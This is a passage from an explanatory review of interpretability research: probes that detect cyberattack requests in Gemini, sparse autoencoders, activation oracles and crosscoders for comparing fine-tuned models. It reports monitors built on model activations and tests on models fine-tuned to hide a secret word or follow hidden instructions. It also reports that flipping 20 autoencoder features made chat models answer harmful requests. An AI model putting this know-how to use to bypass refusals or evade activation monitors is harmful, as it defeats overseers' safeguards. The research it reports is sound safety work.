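A probe can also fail when its task stays the same and only the form of the input changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts and some conversations of several turns. They tested the probes on new data of both kinds and on very long inputs, of which the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

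Each probe's cut-off was fixed in advance on separate validation data, which makes this a stricter test than AUROC. The table gives the percentage of attacks each probe missed and the percentage of benign long inputs it wrongly flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
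| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |

The linear probe gives every token equal weight. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the learned weights helped little when all the training inputs were short. The selected design computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed only 3.03% of long attacks, even though it was trained without long inputs.

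Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better, at 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Either a different architecture or more varied data could therefore handle long inputs. Taking the highest score risks more false alarms on longer inputs, because a longer input gives more chances for one. One design that took the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of benign long inputs.

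Neither remedy was enough for every shift. Even with multi-turn conversations in its training data, the selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and it missed 42% of a set of automatically rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues concluded that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. They also tested a system in which a probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the system had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although these error rates were highly uncertain. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

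## Feature dictionaries and text explainers meant for every task

A probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it once on a model's activations from a large body of text or images. It produces a dictionary of thousands of features, which they hope will describe the model's activations in any later task. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences, again hoping that one tool will work for every task.

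### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector z, with d numbers, as a sum of a few dictionary items. In the common TopK version,

h = TopK(W_e z + b_e)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d.

The encoder matrix W_e has one row for each of s features, where s is usually several times larger than d. It gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix W_d has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in activation space. The output ẑ is therefore a weighted sum of K directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the reconstruction loss

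L = ‖ẑ − z‖²,

averaged over the training activations.

The limit on K pushes each feature towards a single meaning. Without it, the SAE could reproduce z perfectly from features that mean nothing by themselves. Other SAEs let the number of active features vary and add a loss penalty on either that number or the total activation.

An SAE's training loss doesn't depend on any particular task, so the same SAE might serve every task. But its dictionary will mostly cover patterns that are common in its training data. A pattern that is rare there but vital to some application may end up in the reconstruction error, z − ẑ, where no feature describes it.

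### How a feature gets its label

The features of a trained SAE have only numbers to identify them. To label a feature, researchers show a language model texts that activate it strongly, less strongly and not at all, and ask the model to describe what activates it. In SAE experiments published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored such labels by asking the language model to predict how strongly new texts would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations.

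Averages of these scores can mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features each represent a single pair of words, while a few unreadable features do the rest of the reconstruction. Nearly every feature would have an excellent label, so they recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active. More fundamentally, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for transformers with random weights often get label scores similar to those for trained ones, so a readable dictionary is weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

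### One dictionary for several classification tasks

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether ready-made dictionaries could serve several tasks. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a logistic regression for each task. For each text, they summed each feature's activation over all tokens, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. On jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals), harmful requests and toxic comments, these classifiers reached macro-F1 scores above 0.8 and usually beat both word counts and a plain probe on the last token.

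Toxicity classifiers trained on English scored 15 to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Translating the comments into English first did not help. SAE features gave the highest individual scores in these transfers, but their results varied more than the plain probe's. In a preliminary test, the text-trained dictionary also helped classify photographs of food and flowers in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma.

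The comparison favoured the SAE because its classifiers used every token, while the plain probe used only the last. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probe outperformed the plain probe on 2.2% of data sets. When the SAE probe took each feature's highest value over all tokens, its share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also use all tokens, through learned attention weights.

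Their main test covered 113 yes-or-no tasks in Gemma-2-9B, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. For each task they tried five ordinary classifiers and kept the one with the best validation score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. If the SAE captured something the other methods missed, adding these probes should have improved the test results. SAE probes were selected for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. The probes also brought no overall gain when training examples were few, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

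### SAE probes under distribution shift

Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes on eight data sets with a distribution shift, meaning that the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. Some examples were in another language, some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and others were harder versions of the original task. Researchers had reason to expect SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental clues.

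For example, an SAE feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active for the English version and completely inactive for the French one. The label fitted the English examples but did not indicate this failure. Some features do work across languages, such as the "antonym" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but readers cannot identify them from labels alone.

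Irrelevant features accounted for little of the drop in AUROC on altered data. The researchers had a language model rank the features in each probe by relevance, then removed the lower-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on altered data by only 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task, much less than it had fallen because of the shift. Feature labels could also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

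Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on prompts with four jailbreaks and tested them on prompts from new sources with two other jailbreaks. They also included harmless tasks with harmful-looking text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

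Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. Smith and colleagues compared plain probes trained on the reconstruction ẑ with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the new data. A small drop on familiar data therefore does not guarantee that an SAE preserves the information a probe uses on other data.

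SAEs were more useful for finding faults in data. An SAE feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless prompts included questions, and they corrected this before the final comparison. The SAE may therefore have contributed to the plain probe's excellent result. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that exposed many wrong labels in a standard grammar benchmark. On the mislabelled examples, this feature was considerably more accurate than a plain probe trained on the same faulty labels. They could also find such errors with plain probes, so an SAE was convenient but not essential.

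After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems.

### The effect of the dictionary's training data

The SAEs that Google DeepMind originally released for the Gemma chat model were trained on the model's activations from ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, not from its own conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this explained the poor results, so they tried both training new SAEs entirely on chat data and further training the existing ones on a smaller amount of it.

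The two remedies worked about equally well, but closed only about half the gap to the plain probe. Adding the harmful-request prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant further difference. The choice of training data therefore affected how well the SAE worked in a new application, but more relevant data did not make it as good as a probe trained for that application. This evidence comes from one model and one detection task, and the differences between training recipes were small compared with the noise.

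### Predicting which subjects fine-tuning will affect

SAE features have done better at a task for which plain probes are less suited. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics can change its performance in law or engineering, and developers would like to know where before they pay for the training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predict this from the original model in three steps:

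1. Run the model on questions from the fine-tuning data, first alone and then with two worked solutions in the prompt. Let D be the 100 features whose activations change most.
2. Run the model on questions x from another subject, without and with a set C of five worked solutions from that subject.
3. Add up the squared changes in the features from D, and average over the questions: STS = average of Σ (h_j(C, x) − h_j(x))², where the sum runs over the features j in D.

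A high score means the subject depends on features that fine-tuning is likely to change. The method assumes that worked examples in a prompt affect the same features as fine-tuning. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that changed most. The dictionary has 28,672 features, so 100 features chosen at random would include fewer than one of these on average.

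Across subjects in MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the score and the size of the performance change was above 0.75 in all three models tested. The correlation was 0.77 after fine-tuning on code and 0.71 after fine-tuning on health dialogues. Probes on the raw activations showed no meaningful correlation.

These correlations probably overstate how well the method would do on a random subject, because Zhang and colleagues used the subjects with the largest and smallest changes and left out those in between. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction, which mattered little in the mathematics experiment because almost every subject got worse. Qwen's performance fell by 9.8% in engineering and 0.19% in law. The method failed for reinforcement learning, where worked examples were poor predictors of which features would change. The correlation was strong again when the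 researchers used the features that had actually changed, but those are known only after training.

### A human study of vision features

An SAE feature is useful as an explanation only if people can understand it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared how well people could understand the features of six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models: DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images with captions. All were in the same size class except ViT-S, the smaller supervised model.

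Earlier studies had shown people images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues found that people could often answer by elimination. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. An earlier study had ranked the first model above the second, with 83% against 80%, but the second ranks higher when accuracy is measured from these baselines.

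For the new study, they trained an SAE on each model's final representation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each image patch could activate 38 features, out of 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. They trained a linear classifier on each model and picked 559 images from different categories. For each image, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

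Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activated the feature, nine photographs that did so, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each. In one task they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and m the share with lower activation than the image's average. The localizability score is

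s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the image. If 80% of pixels are below the average and the clicked pixel has higher activation than 95% of pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875.

In the other task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate image-and-text model measured plausibility, or how well each description matched the photographs (chance is 0.19). A text model measured agreement, or how similar the descriptions from different people were. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

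| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

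Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these measures and performance at classification, segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. With only six models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with classification accuracy and −0.54 with segmentation, and plausibility correlated at −0.77 with segmentation, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off between capability and readability.

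Interpretability correlated with how concentrated a feature's activity was within an image (0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility). It also tended to be higher in models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was much easier to interpret than DINOv2. This suggests that developers could improve interpretability through training, though six models are too few to separate the effect of locality from that of other differences between them.

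The main result held up in several checks. With a different method of drawing heatmaps, ViT-B still had the highest localizability, although the small supervised model dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP. When each SAE was retrained from a different random start, only 50 to 84% of features had a close match in the new dictionary. Limiting the analysis to these stable features changed localizability by at most 0.033. But if up to half of a dictionary depends on the random start, a single feature is an uncertain basis for explaining several applications.

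The choice of task may also have favoured the supervised models, because the study selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, which is close to what those models learned to do. Selecting features that matter for segmentation or medical images could give a different ranking.

### Features in a fluid-dynamics model

The same question arises within a single scientific task when its settings change. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained an SAE on one layer of Walrus, a foundation model that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, and varied the parameters of the simulation. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid rotates, to choose among more than 20,000 features.

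Some groups of features played similar roles in several setups, but only intermittently, which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald call "piecewise consistency". The features also did not correspond neatly to the components into which physicists normally divide a shear flow. Physicists understand shear flow well, so comparing the features with these components is a more demanding test than asking whether a label sounds plausible. The inconsistency may come from Walrus, the SAE or the choice of layer.

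### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Two publications from autumn 2026 question whether a separate dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons are part of the model, so they do not change with an SAE's training data or random start. But an understandable neuron may not matter in more than one task, and Li and Subramani found that the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped.

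### Models that put activations into words

Pan and colleagues introduced a different kind of general tool in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation vector v. After the second layer, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activation u at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

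u′ = u + ‖u‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers as usual. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

#### Tests on unseen tasks and fine-tuned models

The oracles scored well above chance on seven classification data sets that were not in their training. A harder test used copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained on activations from only the original model, but it identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On copies of a Llama model that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In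 two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that had no access to activations.

These results could also be due to text inversion, in which an explainer reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that, so that it adds nothing to reading the text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, against about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Since the facts were not in the prompt, the oracles must have read some of what fine-tuning had added. But they missed most of it, even though the open models themselves could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

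More varied training helped, as it did for the Gemini probes. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle performed best when trained on all three kinds of example. Each fine-tuned model had learned only one narrow behaviour, so these tests do not show how well an oracle would perform on a model that normal post-training had changed in many ways at once.

#### Vague answers and invented details

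In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) addressed two common complaints about oracles, that they invent details and give answers too vague to check. They blamed part of the problem on the original training questions, which often asked for information that the activations might not contain. They replaced these with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. This and other changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still frequently invented details.

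Asking the oracle the same question several times helped to identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions had an accepted answer.

Some failures came from where the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was set. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it nearly always answered "no", but its AUROC was 0.83 when the researchers compared its scores for "yes" and "no". A user who relied on the oracle's answers would have missed the information in those scores. Further training on narrow tasks did not make oracles better than simple linear probes at those tasks. Oracles are therefore more useful for open-ended questions than for properties that a developer can label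 in advance.

#### Newer explainers and their use in monitoring

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, combines the ideas of an SAE and an oracle. It describes an activation in text and is trained to write descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed, so it needs no questions and answers written in advance. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested these explainers, without retraining the explainers, on twelve fine-tuned models with a secret word. The descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27% of positions in the text. This shows some transfer to altered models, but the models were giving hints about the word, so an explainer might sometimes have guessed it from the hints alone.

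Explainers for different models can also share their main part. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains only a new adapter for each model whose activations the explainer reads. An explainer first trained on a Llama model, then given a new adapter for Qwen3-4B, matched reference answers about as well as one trained fully on Qwen (word-overlap scores of 0.260 and 0.254).

Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers these tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Lindsey wrote in December that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning,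 which makes it more important to monitor activations directly.

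## What fine-tuning keeps and what it changes

Many applications run on a fine-tuned copy of a pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a circuit, probe or feature dictionary made for the original may no longer apply to the copy. If it still applied, researchers could use one explanation of a base model for its chat version and all the specialised copies that other developers make.

### Old mechanisms under new behaviour

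Early studies were encouraging. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small transformers whose abilities they controlled, either by compiling a program into the weights or by training the model on strings from an artificial grammar. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes an ability from pretraining and usually adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. If the original model computes f(x), the fine-tuned one computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

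In one experiment, the original model counted how often one symbol occurred in a string, and fine-tuning trained it to count a different symbol. The researchers could arrange the training strings so that the two counts always differed by a fixed number, q. A model can then keep its old counter and add q, which gives the right answer on these strings and a wrong one on most others.

Several results suggested that fine-tuning had added a wrapper over the model's old abilities without erasing them. Removing a few weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back, and a linear probe could still recover the old answer from the activations. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, a few steps of training on some of the original data restored it. Jain and colleagues saw the same effect in language models trained on simple stories. They warn that a developer who fine-tunes a chat model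 for an unrelated purpose could remove a wrapper that made it safe.

An explanation of f therefore stays true after fine-tuning, but predicting the model's output now also requires an explanation of g. These results come from small models with abilities that the researchers had built in, so they provide little evidence about how often large models work this way.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and asked what one box contained. Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads, in four groups, in the original model. The heads pass along the position of the right box in the list, and the last group uses this position to attend to the object. The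 researchers then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original circuit only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

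Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The heads also performed the same functions in all four models. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the circuit in a fine-tuned model into the original, the original got better at the task. Its later layers could therefore use the improved signal without retraining.

The recovered shares overstate how complete the account of the base model is. Arithmetic training raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, but the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of those 16 points, and the rest depends on other heads. When the researchers traced the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had strengthened the old mechanism and more than doubled the number of heads involved. None of the models was fine-tuned on the box task itself, and fine-tuning directly on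 a task may change its mechanism more.

### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Reusing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would save a great deal of work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs, mostly for Gemma 2 base models, and used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few developers could repeat this for every fine-tuned copy of a model.

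The transfer test used 1,024 responses generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and measured the increase in next-token prediction loss. SAEs trained on the base model increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap was larger for reconstruction error. The chat-model SAEs were also a fairly weak baseline, because their training data contained no real chats.

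Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly old features are active, while adding some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE has no entries for the new features, so its reconstruction gets worse while the loss hardly changes.

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide a missing feature even when that feature is very important. Suppose a feature decides whether the model refuses a request but affects only one token in a thousand. If losing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average rises by only 0.002. An SAE that misses this feature could then pass the loss test and still be useless for studying refusal.

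Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this case. They took the base SAEs for five middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and trained a second set further on chat data. Their summary measure was the share of loss recovered,

(ℓ₀ − ℓ) / (ℓ₀ − ℓ*),

where ℓ* is the chat model's normal loss, ℓ is its loss with the SAE inserted, and ℓ₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. On the model's own responses, the base SAE at layer 12 raised the loss from 0.299 to 0.424, an increase of 42%. The SAE with chat training raised it to 0.331, or 11%. Yet the recovered shares were 0.99 and 1.00. Zeros do so much damage that almost any sensible reconstruction looks nearly perfect beside them.

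The base SAEs scored as high as 1.10 on harmful prompts because the model predicted the prompts better with the SAE than without it. A reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so the score must reflect something other than fidelity. One likely reason is that chat training teaches a model to write responses, not to predict what users type.

The result was clearer for the refusal direction, which Yeo and colleagues computed as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. They passed it through each SAE, and the rebuilt direction had a cosine with the original of 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the chat-trained SAE. Based on the squared cosines, about 26% of the squared length of the base SAE's rebuilt vector was perpendicular to the original direction, compared with 4% for the other.

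Even so, the base dictionaries remained useful. Reversing the activity of 20 features from base SAEs could make the chat versions of Gemma and Llama answer harmful requests. A dictionary can therefore help find influential features in a fine-tuned model even if it is too incomplete to show that a feature is absent.

How well a base SAE transfers also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over many steps. The study tested SAEs from the base model and from the instruction-tuned version at six layers of the tuned model. At layers 1 to 23, the two performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned one, especially while the model was writing responses. Layers close to the output may change most because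 instruction tuning mainly changes what the model writes.

Fine-tuning changes some models too much for their SAEs to transfer. An SAE for Mistral-7B raised the loss by 0.15 in the base model and by 0.16 in a copy fine-tuned on mathematics. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the increase was 0.51 in the base model and 4.21 in a copy fine-tuned on Python code. The average cosine similarity between the activations of the base model and its copy was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The Gemma copy had been trained for chat before it was trained on code, so it started further from its base model. Comparing activations is easy and could serve as a first check before reusing an SAE, but two pairs of models are too few to set a threshold.

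### Crosscoders

A base SAE can at best show that something is missing from its reconstruction. To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers need a dictionary that covers both models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one in 2024, the crosscoder. A common version works as follows:

1. Run models A and B on the same text and record their activations, x_A and x_B, at the same layer.
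2. Give each model its own encoder and average the results: u = ½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B).
3. Keep only the largest entries of u, as in a TopK SAE. This gives one list of active features, z, for both models.
4. Rebuild each model's activations with its own decoder: x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z.
5. Adjust the encoders and decoders to minimise ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖².

Each feature i now has two directions, a_i in model A and b_i in model B, which are the matching columns of the two decoders. The length of a direction indicates how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that model's activations. Researchers compare the lengths with the decoder-norm ratio,

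R_i = ‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖).

If both directions have length 2, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the length is 2 in model A and 0.1 in model B, the ratio is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, and the feature belongs almost entirely to model A. A ratio near 0 means the feature belongs to model B.

The ratio does not measure the angle between the directions. A feature with directions (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in the other has a ratio of 0.5, although the directions are perpendicular. Researchers who compare a model with its fine-tuned copy therefore also need the cosine.

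#### The bias towards shared features

Crosscoders tend to miss the differences they are meant to find. Suppose one feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 in each model, and another would reduce it by 1.5 in model B alone. Training favours the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 2, even though the other feature reduces model B's error more. The limit on active features strengthens this preference, and a change from fine-tuning that appears in only a few texts is unlikely to get a feature.

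In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) demonstrated the bias with artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were present in only one of two models. Crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. To correct this, they divided the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Model A's reconstruction cannot use B's features, so training does not push those features to become shared.

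The divided crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts but produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than making an unnecessary check. The design makes the decoder-norm ratio useless as a test of exclusivity, because every feature reserved for model A has a ratio of exactly 1 whether or not model B represents the same thing. They instead fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and used a language model to judge whether adding the feature had the same effect on both models' writing.

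On this test, the reserved features were exclusive to one model more often than the most extreme features of a standard crosscoder were. When comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the divided crosscoder found several features for Chinese government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only one, broader version of the Chinese feature.

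#### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models trained separately on the same data. One was an ordinary (dense) model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

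A fine-tuned copy inherits the original model's coordinates, so a feature they share should keep roughly the same direction, and a cosine near zero is some evidence that two features differ. Two models trained from scratch can represent the same property in unrelated directions, so a cosine near zero between them is not evidence of a difference.

With a set of features forced to be shared, their best crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts depend on where the researchers drew the line. They used a slightly different formula,

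½ · ((‖dense‖ − ‖MoE‖) / max(‖dense‖, ‖MoE‖) + 1),

and called a feature "dense-only" above 0.7. A feature reaches 0.7 when its length in the mixture of experts is 60% of its length in the dense model, so some "dense-only" features may contribute substantially to both.

#### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for fine-tuned copies. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and the rest for differences, and they train the crosscoder to predict the change in activations as well as the activations themselves. If Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, the extra term in the loss is

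‖Δ − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²,

where D_ft and D_base are the two decoders and z_Δ contains only the features reserved for differences. Shared features cannot help to reduce this term. To make the differences more visible, the researchers also had each model answer ordinary prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that other researchers had each fine-tuned to have one unusual property, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the most extreme ratios and steered the model by adding or subtracting each feature's direction. In all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded in six, and standard crosscoders in four or five. The effects were weakest for a model that had acquired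 a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where steering on unrelated prompts gave inconsistent results.

When Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy, the method found no spurious differences. Every reserved feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour. In the fine-tuned models, usually only the top-ranked of the three candidates had a consistent effect. An extreme ratio is therefore a reason to test a feature, but only intervening on it can show whether it affects behaviour.

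### How further training loses a feature

Crosscoders can also show what happens to features that the original model already had. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe two basic changes. A feature's direction can rotate, or it can shrink, which they call fading. Either can make the feature harder to separate from others in the same layer. They measure how much of the layer's capacity feature i has to itself as

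C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²,

where φ_i is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all features, including i. Take two features whose vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. Each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09), or about 0.41.

A feature can also keep its full capacity but change direction, while later layers still read from the old direction. The information remains, and a new probe could recover it. If the model no longer represents the feature, refitting the probe will not help.

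In a simplified linear model, Masip and colleagues worked out which features are at risk. When the model learns a new task, the average change in φ_i is

−η (Σ_j γ_j S_ij − β_i) w.

Here η is the learning rate, and w is the vector that reads the activations for the new task. γ_j is how strongly w reads feature j, S_ij is the average product of the activities of features i and j in the new data, and β_i is the average product of feature i's activity and the correct output. If feature i is never active in the new data, S_ij and β_i are zero and the feature does not change, although some common training settings, such as weight decay, can make even inactive features fade. Features are most at risk of changing when the new task activates them but uses them differently from the old task or does not use them.

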